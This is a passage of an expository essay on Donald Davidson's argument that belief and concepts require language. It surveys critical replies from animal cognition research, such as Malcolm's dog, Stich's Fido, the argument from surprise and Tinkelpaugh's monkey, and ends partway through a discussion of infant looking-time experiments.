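# Do belief and concepts require language? Davidson's argument, the replies from animal cognition, and text-trained models

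## What does the argument claim, and in what terms?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether creatures without language, such as dogs, apes and human infants, can have beliefs. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) argued that they cannot. In his view, only a creature that can interpret the speech of others has beliefs, and a creature without beliefs has no desires, intentions or concepts either. He did not dispute that animals perceive, learn and tell things apart, but he denied that any of this amounts to thinking that something is so.

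Most people, including most philosophers, find this hard to accept. Some have criticized Davidson's reasoning step by step, while others have compared it with the findings of comparative psychologists, who run experiments on the minds of different species. Language models trained only on text raise the reverse question of whether language is enough for belief and concepts, since they use words fluently but have never perceived the things those words describe, such as dogs.

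### Belief, propositional attitude and concept

To believe something, in the sense at issue, is to take it to be true, even without conviction or reflection. Someone who walks to the bus stop believes that the buses are running, but may never put this into words. The clause after "that" states a proposition, which is something that can be true or false.

Belief is one of many ways of relating to a proposition. Murphy explains in the teaching notes *Donald Davidson* that if something can be true, a person can also hope that it is true, fear that it is true or intend to make it true. Philosophers call all of these propositional attitudes, a term that Bertrand Russell coined. In *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, Ludwig distinguishes the kind of attitude from its content. A patient may believe that she will get well and also want to get well, which makes two attitudes with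 one content. One content can follow from another, support it or contradict it, so philosophers discuss propositional attitudes and rationality together. They disagree about what propositions are (candidates include sentences, sets of possible worlds and states of affairs), but Davidson's argument does not depend on settling that.

A concept is what a thinker uses to think of things as being of a kind. A child with the concept of a dog can think that this animal is a dog, wonder whether a fox is one too, and remember that dogs sometimes bite. A vending machine sorts coins by size and weight without thinking of anything as a coin. All sides agree that animals sort things, often very finely. Much of the dispute is about what more a concept requires. Davidson held that having a concept means judging that some things fall under it and others do not. Since judging is forming a belief, it follows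 that a creature without beliefs has no concepts.

The most important concept in the argument is the concept of belief, which is the understanding that someone can take something to be so and be wrong. A woman uses this concept when she watches her husband set off for a shop that closed an hour ago and thinks, "He thinks it's still open." She can also apply it to herself, as when she finds that the keys she thought were in her bag are on the table. In *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, Couto (2022) likewise explains Davidson's notion as a grasp of the contrast between what is the case and what one thinks is the case.

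### The steps

Davidson never wrote his main argument out as a numbered list. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), reconstructs it from two of his essays, and Ludwig independently arrives at almost the same wording:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitude has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has a language.
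4. Therefore a creature that has any propositional attitude has a language, and a creature without a language has no propositional attitudes.

According to step 1, all the other propositional attitudes depend on belief. Someone who fears that the neighbour's dog will bite must believe, among other things, that the neighbour has a dog. Wanting a drink leads someone to open the fridge only if they believe there is something to drink in it.

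Step 2 is more unusual. Many philosophers hold that thinking about something requires a concept of it, so nobody can believe that the kettle is on without some concept of a kettle. Davidson held that the believer must also have the concept of belief, even though the thought is not about anyone's mind. He defended this mainly by appealing to surprise, which he took to involve noticing that one's earlier belief was false.

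For step 3, Davidson relied on what he called triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses. He thought the idea of being right or wrong about a shared world could arise only in such an exchange, and only if it included speech.

Roskies points out that the argument is valid, meaning that if the first three steps are true, the fourth must be too. So anyone who wants to say that the dog believes the cat is up the tree has to reject one of the first three steps or else show that the dog has a language. Roskies mentions evidence that some parrots, apes and dogs have learned to use or respond to words, but she grants Davidson that animals lack language in his sense. She does so partly because a sufficiently talented parrot would at most show that parrots can have beliefs, which would leave the link between belief and language unchallenged.

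Davidson made the argument in different ways over a quarter of a century. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) he argued that only "an interpreter of the speech of another" can have thoughts. In "Rational Animals" (1982) he asked what makes an animal, or anything else, rational, and answered that it is having propositional attitudes. He left the case of computers undecided. In the essay's opening, which PhilArchive reproduces, he wrote, "Neither an infant one week old nor a snail is a rational creature." The infant will probably become one, but the snail will not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* quotes his two-sentence summary of his reasoning, which matches steps 2 and 3. In "What Thought Requires" (2001) he argued that a creature that cannot entertain the thought that it may be wrong has no concepts and no thoughts.

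If having any concept requires having beliefs, and having any belief requires having the concept of belief, then neither concepts nor beliefs can come first, and Davidson accepted this. In Ludwig's summary, a creature has thought, rationality and language all together or not at all. Davidson held in "Thought and Talk" that neither speech nor thought explains the other, and that neither can be understood without the other. His position therefore differs from a cruder view with which readers sometimes confuse it, that thinking is talking silently to oneself, which Ludwig attributes to Plato.

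### What it takes to have a language

Davidson's argument depends on what he means by "language". According to Roskies, he required the ability to speak, to express one's thoughts, and to understand the speech and propositional attitudes of others. Vervet monkeys' alarm calls would not meet this standard, even though other monkeys in the group take cover when they hear them. A monkey that reacts this way may just be disposed to take cover at that sound. A hearer who interprets the call works out what the caller means and believes, and can therefore conclude that the caller has made a mistake.

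Couto explains that Davidson, despite tying thought to language, did not think two people need to share a language to understand each other. A French speaker and a Galician speaker can manage if each can work out what the other means by his own words. Davidson cared about this skill of interpreting rather than a common set of rules. But he did require a language that others can hear or see and interpret. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who also tied thought to language, meant an inner code in which the brain represents things, and which a creature might have without ever speaking or understanding a word. A dog with such a code would still lack a language in Davidson's sense.

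Davidson's emphasis on interpreting comes from a thought experiment he called radical interpretation, which he adapted from his teacher W. V. O. Quine. Someone arrives among speakers of an unknown language, with no dictionary and no knowledge of what they believe. The newcomer can observe what the speakers say and what is happening around them, and Davidson assumed that the newcomer can also tell which sentences they hold true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the difficulty as a circle: the interpreter needs to know what the speakers believe to work out what their words mean, and needs the meanings to work out the beliefs. Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both, and the interpreter observes only the combined result. Davidson started from the principle of charity, the assumption that the speakers are largely consistent and that their beliefs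 about their surroundings are largely true. If they make the same sounds whenever a rabbit runs past, the interpreter guesses that the sounds are about rabbits and checks the guess against further utterances. The interpreter then revises the assigned beliefs and meanings in light of each other until they fit. The finished theory states the conditions under which each sentence of the language is true. For German, it would include the statement that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

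Davidson was offering more than a method for finding out what someone believes. He thought that beliefs and meanings are by their nature things an interpreter could discover from public evidence, so there is no further fact about what a person believes beyond the best interpretation of what she says and does. Roskies calls this interpretationism. As she observes, it does not by itself exclude animals, because a dog's behavior can also be interpreted, and Davidson would not have denied beliefs to a person who happened to keep silent. The numbered argument excludes animals by adding a requirement. A believer must have the concept of belief as well as being interpretable by others, and on Davidson's view a creature can acquire that concept only by being an interpreter itself.

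### A forerunner and two rival views

René Descartes had already made speech the test of thought in the seventeenth century. He wrote that animals have calls and gestures that express fear, hunger or anger, but never put signs together to declare a thought. He argued that a lack of organs could not explain this, because parrots and magpies can pronounce words and people born deaf invent signs. Low intelligence could not explain it either, because even the dullest human beings talk. Infants do not talk, but unlike animals, they begin to as they grow up. He concluded that animals do not speak because they have no thoughts to express, and he called speech "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body".

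Davidson's conclusion sounds the same as Descartes', and Couto notes that readers often place him in Descartes' tradition, but his reasoning is quite different. Descartes treats speech as evidence of thought and its absence as something to be explained, so a better explanation would defeat his argument. Davidson holds that the link between language and belief is part of what it is to have a belief. Infants illustrate the difference, since Descartes allowed that they could think before they could speak. Immanuel Kant's argument is closer in form to Davidson's. In Ludwig's summary, Kant held that only fully rational beings have beliefs and that only beings with language are fully rational.

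In *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000), Hans-Johann Glock, a philosopher at the University of Zürich, sorted the possible views of animal thought into three. He called Davidson's view, that creatures without language have no thoughts, lingualism. Mentalism, the opposite view, holds that animals' thoughts differ from human thoughts only in degree, because their senses give them different material to work with. Couto attributes this view to Christopher Peacocke. On an intermediate view, animals have thoughts, but only simple ones. Couto gives Anthony Kenny as an example, and Glock himself defends a version that he credits to common sense and to Ludwig Wittgenstein. Murphy reports a remark of Wittgenstein's that illustrates this view, that we can say a dog expects its master to beat it, but not that it expects its master to beat it tomorrow. Murphy reads Davidson as explaining and defending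 the remark. Taken literally, however, the remark implies that the dog has an expectation, which Davidson would not allow.

Couto disagrees with Glock's classification of Davidson, arguing that he was a sceptic about animal thought and never meant to deny it outright. On her reading, he held that "Fido believes his owner is home" may be a useful way to explain why Fido wags his tail, as it can be useful to say what a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile "believes", but that without speech we could never establish that Fido literally believes it. She can point to passages in which Davidson discusses how anyone could confirm that such attitudes exist, and to his admission in "Thought and Talk" that one line of reasoning there was a proposal readers were free to refuse. Her reading fits those passages better than it fits the main argument. Steps 2 and 3 state what a creature needs in order to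 have a belief, and if both are true, Fido has none, whether or not anyone can check.

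## Can we say what an animal believes?

In the early 1970s the American philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story to show that dogs think. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog misses the swerve and runs on to the oak, where it rears up on its hind legs, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. People watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up that oak. Malcolm held that they would almost certainly be right and would have exactly the kind of evidence such a claim needs.

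Davidson, in *Racionalne životinje*, the Bosnian translation of "Rational Animals", points out that this evidence rests on many assumptions. The people at the window see a dog run, paw and bark. To infer a belief from this, they assume that the dog wants to catch the cat, that this desire and a belief about where the cat is made it run to the oak, and that it barks out of frustration because it can't climb. So anyone entitled to credit the dog with the belief is also entitled to credit it with desires and intentions.

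The oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight. Davidson asks whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, and whether it thinks that the cat went up the same tree as the last time the dog chased it. He finds these questions hard to make sense of, and concludes that there seems to be no way to distinguish between quite different things the dog might believe.

### Which description of the tree?

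The questions make good sense when asked about a human observer. Suppose a woman at the window also missed the swerve and believes the cat is up the oak, but has no idea how old any of the trees are. "She believes the cat is up the oak" is true and "She believes the cat is up the oldest tree in sight" is false, although both descriptions refer to the same tree. Philosophers call this feature of belief reports intensionality. It arises because a belief report is supposed to capture how the believer thinks of a thing as well as which thing it is. Davidson treated it as a test. He thought it doubtful that someone who uses "believes" without caring which description goes into the report is reporting a propositional attitude at all.

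The woman can settle the matter by answering a question. Without speech, people are hard to interpret too. Couto repeats an example from "Thought and Talk" in which someone pulls on both ends of a piece of string. The person may want to move the string in two directions at once, or may be testing one arm against the other. Once we learn that the person only wants to break the string, we can rule out the other explanations. The dog will never tell us what it is thinking, and Davidson thought that behavior without speech could not support the fine distinctions people make when they report one another's beliefs.

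This can be read as an argument that the dog believes nothing because nobody can establish what it believes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Searle and Colin McGinn read it that way and rejected it, since failing to prove what an animal thinks does not prove that it thinks nothing. They were objecting to a form of verificationism, the view that a creature has no thoughts unless someone could verify what they are.

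Davidson denied relying on any such principle. He assumed that an observer can, in the right conditions, find out what someone else believes, but he had not said what evidence would be necessary or sufficient for this, or defined thought in terms of evidence. He also held that people usually know their own beliefs without observing anything, so observation is not the only way to know about a thought. On the Encyclopedia's reading, he meant the argument only to undermine our confidence when we say how an animal thinks of something.

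Even for that modest purpose, the argument is weaker than it looks, because behavior can rule out some descriptions. Suppose a researcher tests the dog in other gardens, where the oak is a sapling and the oldest tree is a pear, and finds that it searches by movement and scent, never by the age of a tree. That would be a good reason to drop "the oldest tree in sight" as a description of its belief. The Encyclopedia reports that several philosophers, among them Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, have proposed choosing between descriptions this way, by studying what animals can tell apart under varied conditions. The word "oak" would still mean more to us than a dog could show it grasps. To deal with this, they stipulate that in reports about animals such words mean no more than the behavior calls for.

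### What else would the dog have to believe?

We could also report the dog's belief without saying how the dog thinks of the tree. Instead of saying that the dog thinks the cat went up that oak, we could say that there is an oak which the dog thinks the cat went up. Philosophers call this a *de re* report. Because it only identifies the object the belief is about, "the oldest tree in sight" would be just as accurate as "that oak".

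Davidson replied that this spares the reporter from finding a description that the believer would accept, but still implies that one exists. The dog must think of the tree in some way, and Davidson thought it could not think of it as a tree unless it also had many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No particular one of these beliefs is required, but if a creature has hardly any of them, there is no reason to say that its belief is about a tree, let alone an oak. The same applies to beliefs about the cat.

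This is the argument from holism, the view that a belief has its content only through its connections with many other beliefs. Some of these are general, such as that cats can scratch and climb, and others are particular, such as that the cat which ran past a moment ago is still nearby. Beliefs are also connected logically, and a thought with different logical connections would be a different thought. Davidson inferred that nobody's beliefs can be thoroughly incoherent. He added that hoping, fearing or doubting that the cat went up the oak requires as large a background of beliefs as believing it does.

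Most of the background must also be true. In "Thought and Talk", Davidson asks whether some ancient people really believed that the earth was flat (quoted at length in Stich 1979, *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*). He writes that "too much mistake simply blurs the focus." The earth is one of several large, cool bodies that circle a very hot star, and if someone believes none of this, it becomes less clear that their belief is about the earth.

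Davidson used holism to cast doubt on *de re* reports as well as on finer ones. Whichever belief we first attribute to a dog, he argued, the dog would need other beliefs to have it, and we soon reach some that we have no idea how to look for. He accepted that explaining animals' behavior by beliefs and desires works well, but he compared us to a bystander who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and explains one's path by saying that it wants to destroy a plane. The bystander has good grounds for this explanation but is wrong. Someone who knows that engineers built the missile to serve their own aims can explain its path without attributing aims to it. Davidson conceded that animals behave much more like us than missiles do, and that we usually have no better explanation of their behavior. The comparison therefore shows that an explanation by beliefs can succeed when there are no beliefs,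 but it gives no reason to think that this happens with dogs.

The two arguments also conflict. If the dog has no beliefs about how old things are, then by holism it can't believe that the cat went up the oldest tree, so something about the dog favours one description over another. Davidson could answer that holism also rules out "oak", "tree" and every other description we might try. But then his case depends entirely on how large a background of other beliefs a belief needs, which he never specified.

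### Armstrong's proposal and Fido's bones

The philosopher David Armstrong defended *de re* reports in 1973, before "Rational Animals" appeared. He argued that when we say a dog believes its master is at the door, we don't claim to know exactly how the dog thinks of any of this. We mean that the dog has a concept that picks out the same person as our phrase "the dog's master", another that picks out the same object as "the door", and a third that applies to more or less the same pairs of things as "at". In his view, the dog's belief has an exact content made up of these concepts, but we don't know it yet, and animal psychologists may take generations to find out.

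Stich raised two objections. One is that no report in English works like this. An ordinary *de re* report lets us swap names for the same thing, but Armstrong also needs to swap predicates that apply to the same things. Suppose Jones believes that the head of department is going to audit his class and, by coincidence, the people who are going to audit it are exactly those who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. It doesn't follow, on any reading, that Jones believes the head of department has seen a giant panda born in captivity. Stich called this objection superficial, since Armstrong could introduce a new verb that allows these swaps.

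His more serious objection is that no amount of research would reveal the content of an animal's belief. Fido does tricks for bones and gnaws them for hours, but he would take no interest in the collarbone of a blue whale, and a plastic bone coated in flavoured soy protein would fool him. Suppose psychologists listed every shape, texture and molecule that sets off his response. They would know exactly which objects fall under Fido's concept, but they still couldn't say what he believes when he sees one. He doesn't believe that there is a bone in front of him, because his concept isn't our concept of a bone. Nor does he believe that there is an object with a certain geometry and certain molecules on its surface, because only someone who knows some geometry and chemistry could believe that.

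Stich traced the difficulty to the way people assign content. We are comfortable saying what someone believes only if their other beliefs in that area largely match our own. He thought Davidson was close to the truth but should have stressed shared beliefs rather than true ones. If someone lacked most of our beliefs about trees but held no false ones, it would be as hard to say what they believed as it would be for someone who was wrong about trees.

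Stich argued that the everyday concept of belief combines two features that normally go together. First, a belief arises from perception and inference and works with desires to produce action. A man who saw his wife put beer in the fridge goes there when he wants a beer, and a similar explanation fits a dog's behavior. Second, we can put the content of a belief into words. Stich thought that dogs have states with the first feature, but that we can't state the content of those states.

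Either way of classifying these states raises a problem. If they are beliefs, then some beliefs are neither true nor false, because there is no sentence whose truth would settle the matter. If they are not beliefs, then whether a creature has beliefs depends on how much it resembles us. A scientist of the distant future, explaining a theory that has nothing in common with ours, would have no beliefs, and no serious psychology could use such a category. Stich concluded that animals partly do and partly don't have beliefs. He thought that our concept of belief doesn't settle the question and that more facts about dogs wouldn't help.

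The bone example supports a weaker conclusion than Stich drew from it. It shows that we can know what a concept applies to and still have no short English phrase for it, which is a limitation of English. Whether a belief is true doesn't obviously depend on our having such a phrase. If Fido saw his master bury a bone and digs there after someone has removed it, there is a good sense in which he has got something wrong, whatever words best describe his mistake.

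### Content from success, and content by degrees

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez developed that thought into a method. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts from the idea that true beliefs lead a creature to act in ways that satisfy its desires. An observer can therefore work backwards from an action to the content of the belief behind it. Malcolm's dog wants the cat and goes to the oak. Going there can get it the cat only if the cat is in the oak, so that is what the dog believes. The dog fails because the cat is in the maple and its belief is false. An observer can say this without knowing how a dog thinks of trees.

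This gives animal beliefs the truth and falsity that Stich thought they had lost, but it doesn't answer Davidson's original question. That afternoon the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, so the dog would succeed in the same circumstances whether it believed the cat was up the oak or up the oldest tree. To tell the two beliefs apart, the observer has to vary the setting, as in the experiment with the other gardens. The method also assumes that we already know what the dog wants, and Davidson's question applies to the desire too. The dog might want the cat, the neighbour's pet, or the small furry thing that runs.

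In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen reject the demand for exact content. They think we can often tell that an animal has beliefs without knowing what those beliefs are. An ant that detects oleic acid on a dead nestmate carries the body out of the nest, so we can predict what it will do just from knowing that it has registered the smell. Harry, who believes the sun is shining, may go to the beach for a tan or stay at home for fear of skin cancer, so his belief alone doesn't let us predict what he will do. A belief can combine with many desires and other beliefs, so we can recognize it by flexible behavior across many situations.

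Learning alone isn't enough for belief. The piping plover, a small shorebird, lures predators away from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing. It can learn that a particular person is harmless, but this only changes when it puts on the same performance. Starzak and Newen conclude that flexibility comes in degrees, so an animal's states can be more or less belief-like. They can also be more belief-like on one subject than on another. Vervet monkeys' representations of eagles, snakes and leopards are each tied to a particular way of escaping, while the monkeys use what they know about social relations in many ways.

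Starzak and Newen point out that reports of what people believe are rarely exact about content either. They borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. A boy called Davy comes home in tears from his first day at school, and his mother tells his father that Davy thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Davy doesn't know that she is Mexican, but the report still explains his tears. Similarly, when we say that a three-year-old believes Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, we don't assume she could define "uncle". We adjust for her age, and Starzak and Newen think we can adjust for a species in the same way.

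Starzak and Newen apply this to rats in a maze with eight arms. The rats can learn that if they find ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning, they will find chocolate in arm 7 at midday. They describe what the rats have learned as a structure with slots for a kind of food, a location and a time, which the rats can quickly reorganize when the rules change. They count this as a basic belief whose approximate content explains where the rats go.

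For Malcolm's dog, I would call "It thinks the cat is up that tree" a fair approximation and "It thinks the cat is up the oldest tree in sight" a poor one, because the second suggests an interest in age that the dog doesn't have. Davidson would have objected that something can approximate a belief without being one. He allowed for borderline cases, but he thought that attitudes come only in large connected sets, so the gap between having none and having one is very wide. Starzak and Newen reply that if some networks are too poor for belief and others are rich enough, there must be intermediate ones, and nobody has found a sharp line. They seem to have the better case here. Holism requires a belief to be connected to others, but it doesn't specify how many connections are needed, and a rat that combines information about food, place and time already has some.

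### Could two people share a belief?

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore attacked holism, the view that background beliefs fix what a belief is about. In the Encyclopedia's summary, they object that no two people ever share all, or even nearly all, of their background beliefs. If holism were true, a botanist and a child could never have a belief about the same tree. They obviously can, so holism must be wrong.

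Davidson answered charges of this kind in "What Thought Requires", a 2001 essay reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson 2004). He said he needed only a modest holism. Concepts get their content partly from their connections with one another and partly from what causes people to apply them, and some concepts are tied to perception much more directly than others. He suggested looking at the matter as a radical interpreter would. People are so alike that the interpreter's first guess about a sentence tied to visible things is often right, and logical patterns then help with the rest. For example, anyone who accepts "John is taller than Sam" also accepts "Sam is shorter than John". The botanist and the child can share a concept, in any sense that communication requires, without sharing all their beliefs.

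This is a good answer to Fodor and Lepore, but it weakens the case against the dog. If a child can have beliefs about trees with far fewer background beliefs than a botanist, having fewer still doesn't by itself rule out the dog. Davidson needed a difference in kind, and he proposed one in the same essay. He held that thought requires the logical structure that lets speakers talk about "some" and "all" and refer back to a thing with a pronoun, along with concepts of physical objects, places, times, and cause and effect. He doubted that any nonhuman animal meets this standard. Starzak and Newen's rats keep track of kinds of food, places and times, so they appear to meet at least part of it, unless only a speaker's way of keeping track counts. Davidson insisted on that restriction, but his holism doesn't justify it.

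### Doubt or denial?

Neither argument proves that animals lack beliefs, so both fit Couto's reading of Davidson as a sceptic. Some of Davidson's remarks also fit it well. In "Rational Animals" he wrote that the considerations he had offered so far, intensionality and holism, suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". In 1987, discussing monkeys that cry out at danger, he added in brackets, "I am not arguing that they don't have intentions or beliefs".

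Couto raises a serious difficulty for her own reading. Davidson held that all interpretation, including the interpretation of speech, leaves some alternatives open. If open alternatives are a reason to doubt that dogs think, they are also a reason to doubt that people do, a conclusion he never accepted. In an earlier paper, Couto replied that speech leaves less room for doubt, but she now thinks this reply fails because some doubt remains. She now answers that, for Davidson, to call an event mental is to describe it in a certain way, and language supplies the standards of reason that such descriptions need. On this reading, he did not regard beliefs as objects inside a creature's head. She admits that this may not answer the objection.

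It also counts against reading him as a sceptic. A sceptic thinks that there is a fact about what Fido believes, but that we can't know it. If beliefs are what a good interpretation would find, rather than hidden objects, it is hard to see what that unknowable fact could be. Davidson himself went further in "Rational Animals". He wrote that a creature has no thoughts unless its behavior actually has the complex pattern that would justify attributing them, and he believed that only language users show such a pattern. Starzak and Newen also read him as arguing that animals have no beliefs, not merely that we can't tell.

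A footnote in the same essay supports the same reading. Couto quotes Davidson's remark there that only men and women have a language, or anything enough like one to justify attributing propositional thoughts to them, and she takes this to fall short of denying thought to other creatures. But just before that remark, Davidson says he had lectured at least ten times under the title "Why Animals Can't Think" and had maintained in those lectures, as in the essay, that only creatures with language can think.

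By 2001 Davidson was blunter, writing in "What Thought Requires" that "speechless creatures lack the conceptual framework which supports propositional attitudes." He said that animals see, hear and smell all sorts of things but do not perceive that anything is the case. He allowed that his attitude might be provincial, and claimed only "good reason" to suppose that no other animal thinks. He was therefore denying that other animals think while admitting that he could be mistaken, whereas Couto reads him as holding that nobody could ever know. Her reading is right about the arguments from intensionality and holism, which he said fell short of a proof. To deny that animals have beliefs, rather than just doubt it, he needed the further claim that nobody can believe anything without having the concept of belief.

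## Does having a belief require the concept of belief?

Davidson claimed that a creature with any beliefs must have some beliefs about beliefs, and must therefore have the concept of belief. Most people would say instead that a dog can believe its owner is at the door without having any idea what a belief is. Davidson didn't think that all thinking is self-conscious, or that anyone who thinks it is raining must also think "I am thinking that it is raining".

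Malcolm, who told the story of the dog and the oak, held a milder view. He allowed that the dog thinks the cat went up the tree, because it is aware of this. But he denied that the dog has the thought that the cat went up the tree, because the dog would then have to be aware of its own awareness, and he believed that only a creature with language could be. Davidson said his own distinction between having a belief and having the concept of belief was close to Malcolm's. But he thought that a creature that cannot think about beliefs has none, so no creature is in the position Malcolm assigned to the dog.

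Nobody can make a promise without some idea of what promising is, but a baby can have a fever without knowing what a fever is. Davidson in effect held that belief is like promising in this respect, so that having a belief requires the concept of belief. He needed an argument for this because most of us start out assuming that belief is like a fever.

### The coin in the pocket

Suppose a man believes that there is a coin in his pocket. He empties the pocket, finds no coin and is surprised. In "Rational Animals", Davidson drew the concept of belief out of this small event, roughly as follows:

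1. A creature that has beliefs can be surprised, because something might happen that would change its mind.
2. Surprise takes more than believing at one moment that there is a coin and at the next that there isn't. The man must be aware of the contrast between what he believed and what he believes now.
3. To be aware of that contrast is to believe that the earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief.
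4. So a creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.

Davidson distinguished surprise from being startled. A loud bang can startle a creature that had no belief about whether there would be a bang. He was inclined to think that everyone who is surprised believes that some earlier belief was false, but he said he needed only the weaker claim that nobody could have the large stock of beliefs that any single belief requires without sometimes being surprised in this way. He also called surprise about some things a necessary and sufficient condition of thought.

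The argument is weakest between the first two steps. Davidson's reason for saying that believers can be surprised is that they can change their minds. It is plausible that they can, since a state that no evidence could shift would hardly be a belief. But he says that surprise involves "a further step" beyond a change of mind, so his reason doesn't show that believers can be surprised. He needed to show that every believer can take the further step, and in "Rational Animals" he simply says that he wants to claim this.

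Davidson did discuss a creature that seems to reflect on its beliefs without language. The philosopher Donald Weiss had imagined Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth and grows up alone while people watch him through one-way mirrors. Arthur can soften metal in a fire and hammer it flat. One day he finds a shiny new metal that stays hard. He tries again more slowly, then sits still for fifteen minutes, staring ahead. Finally he leaps up, piles wood on the fire, heats the metal again and hammers it out. Weiss concluded that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson objected that Weiss's description of Arthur's movements begged the question, but he agreed that if Arthur is surprised, he has reflective thoughts and therefore beliefs.

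In Weiss's story, Arthur stops and thinks, but it isn't obvious that he reflects on his own beliefs. He could have solved his problem by thinking only about metal and fire. The metal was still hard, and a hotter fire might soften it.

### Surprise as a conflict between contents

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has explained how a creature could be surprised without thinking about its beliefs. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account, the brain contains a mechanism that detects conflicts between the contents of beliefs. In the coin example, it receives the inputs that there is a coin in the pocket and that there is no coin in the pocket, but not the information that the man believes either of these things. When the inputs conflict, the mechanism releases chemicals that heighten alertness, widens the eyes and turns attention to the empty pocket. Carruthers holds that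 to be surprised is to be aware of these changes in oneself.

Both inputs are about a pocket, not about anyone's beliefs, and they conflict no matter who believes them. So the mechanism can operate in a creature that has never thought about a belief.

The reaction Carruthers describes differs from startle because it depends on what the creature believed. A bang startles whoever hears it, but an empty pocket triggers this reaction only in someone who believed there was something in it. Below, *simple surprise* means the reaction Carruthers describes, and *reflective surprise* means the realization that one's earlier belief was false.

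The mechanism must respond to conflicts among the man's beliefs and not to conflicts with what he merely imagines, since he can imagine a coin in his pocket, find the pocket empty and feel no surprise. It can do this without representing which contents he believes, as long as it is connected to his beliefs and not to his daydreams. Similarly, a thermostat in the bedroom responds to the bedroom's temperature without representing which room it is in.

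A defender of Davidson could also say that Carruthers takes too much for granted. He describes an input with the content that there is a coin in the pocket, and Davidson questioned whether a speechless creature has any state with such a content. This is true, but it doesn't save the argument from surprise. Carruthers only needs to show that, if animals have beliefs, they could discover that the world is not as they took it to be, and react accordingly, without the concept of belief.

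According to the Encyclopedia, John Searle and Michael Tye also reject Davidson's claim, for a more general reason. They agree that beliefs are by nature open to revision in light of sensory evidence, but they hold that a creature can revise its beliefs without being aware of doing so.

### Can the argument do without surprise?

Davidson had defended the same claim earlier without mentioning surprise. In "Thought and Talk" he wrote, "Someone cannot have a belief unless he understands the possibility of being mistaken" (Fellows quotes the full passage in *Animal Belief*). Understanding that possibility means grasping the difference between true and false belief, and whoever grasps that has the concept of belief. Paul Moser also restated the argument in 1983 without the appeal to surprise.

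Such a version avoids disputes about what surprise is, but its opening claim is very close to the conclusion, and critics can simply deny it. A belief must be able to be mistaken, since otherwise it would not be true or false, but it doesn't follow that the believer must understand this. A map can be wrong without understanding anything, and a toddler who looks for her shoes in the wrong cupboard seems to be mistaken whether or not she has the concept of a mistake.

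The philosopher Roger Fellows, who sides with Davidson, asked why a creature must be able to monitor its beliefs when changes in the world can cancel, modify or create them without any reflection on its part. He tried to answer by starting from concepts. To believe that there is a bone on the lawn, a creature needs the concept of a bone, which in his view involves more than responding correctly to the bones it meets. If everything red were round and everything round were red, the words "red" and "round" would apply to the same things, but they would still express two concepts, because something could have been red without being round. Fellows inferred that having a concept requires the ability to think about what would be the case if things were different.

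Fellows then asked how anyone does that, and borrowed an answer from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. To decide whether this bone would taste of anything if it were plastic, you suppose that it is plastic and add that to what you already believe. If the result is inconsistent, you change as little as you can to make it consistent. Then you see whether it follows that the bone would have no taste. Fellows pointed out that logicians define consistency in terms of truth, since a set of beliefs is consistent if all of them could be true together. He concluded that a creature that reasons this way has the concept of truth, and that a creature with the concept of truth has the concept of belief.

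The conclusion doesn't follow, because a creature can keep its beliefs consistent without having the concept of consistency, just as people speak grammatically without having heard of grammar. Fellows's requirement would also be impossible to meet. If a creature could keep its beliefs consistent only by thinking about them, those thoughts would also need to be consistent, which would take more thoughts, and so on without end. At some point a believer has to drop one belief on acquiring another without first considering whether both could be true.

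His example of the red and round things also proves less than he thought. Suppose a dog has only ever found food under red balls. A trainer can offer it a red cube and a green ball and see where it looks. The dog's choice would be evidence of whether it had been going by color or by shape, and it could choose without thinking about a merely possible world.

David Beisecker's *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) replies to a version of this argument that Fellows published in *Philosophy*. Beisecker found Davidson's defence of his two premises too compressed to be convincing, and Fellows's additions did not persuade him either. He also doubted that the concept of belief deserves the special importance that both men gave it. This doubt is more basic than objections about surprise, because one can agree that a believer must be able to make and correct mistakes, yet see no reason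 why it must have the concept of belief.

### Finding the wrong thing

Roskies has noted that Davidson's appeal to surprise made his view easier to test, because animals and infants can show surprise without speaking. In 1928, the psychologist Otto Tinkelpaugh described an experiment in which he let a macaque watch him put a piece of banana under one of two cups. He then hid the cups behind a screen for a while and replaced the banana with lettuce. The monkey went to the correct cup, lifted it and reached out, but stopped before touching the lettuce. She looked in and around the cup and over the floor, and sometimes turned and shrieked at the people watching. She usually left the lettuce where it was. But when Tinkelpaugh hid lettuce from the start, the monkeys ate it.

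This was more than startle, because the monkey reacted differently in the ordinary lettuce trials, where she found the same food under the same kind of cup but had seen lettuce go in. She must have kept some record of the banana. It is harder to say that she thought her earlier belief was false. Tinkelpaugh saw her search, but a monkey that wants banana and has a record of banana in that spot has reason to search whether or not she thinks about the record. He also described individual animals rather than group averages, so his study shows that a monkey can react like this but gives little evidence of how often monkeys do.

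Developmental psychologists have used a more controlled method, which relies on infants' tendency to look longer at events that violate their expectations. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll on a stage, raised a screen in front of it, and let them see a hand put a second doll behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, there were sometimes two dolls and sometimes only one, because someone had removed a doll through a hidden door. The infants looked longer when there was only one. Other infants saw two dolls at the start and a hand taking one away, and they looked longer when two remained. Her first experiment had 32 infants.

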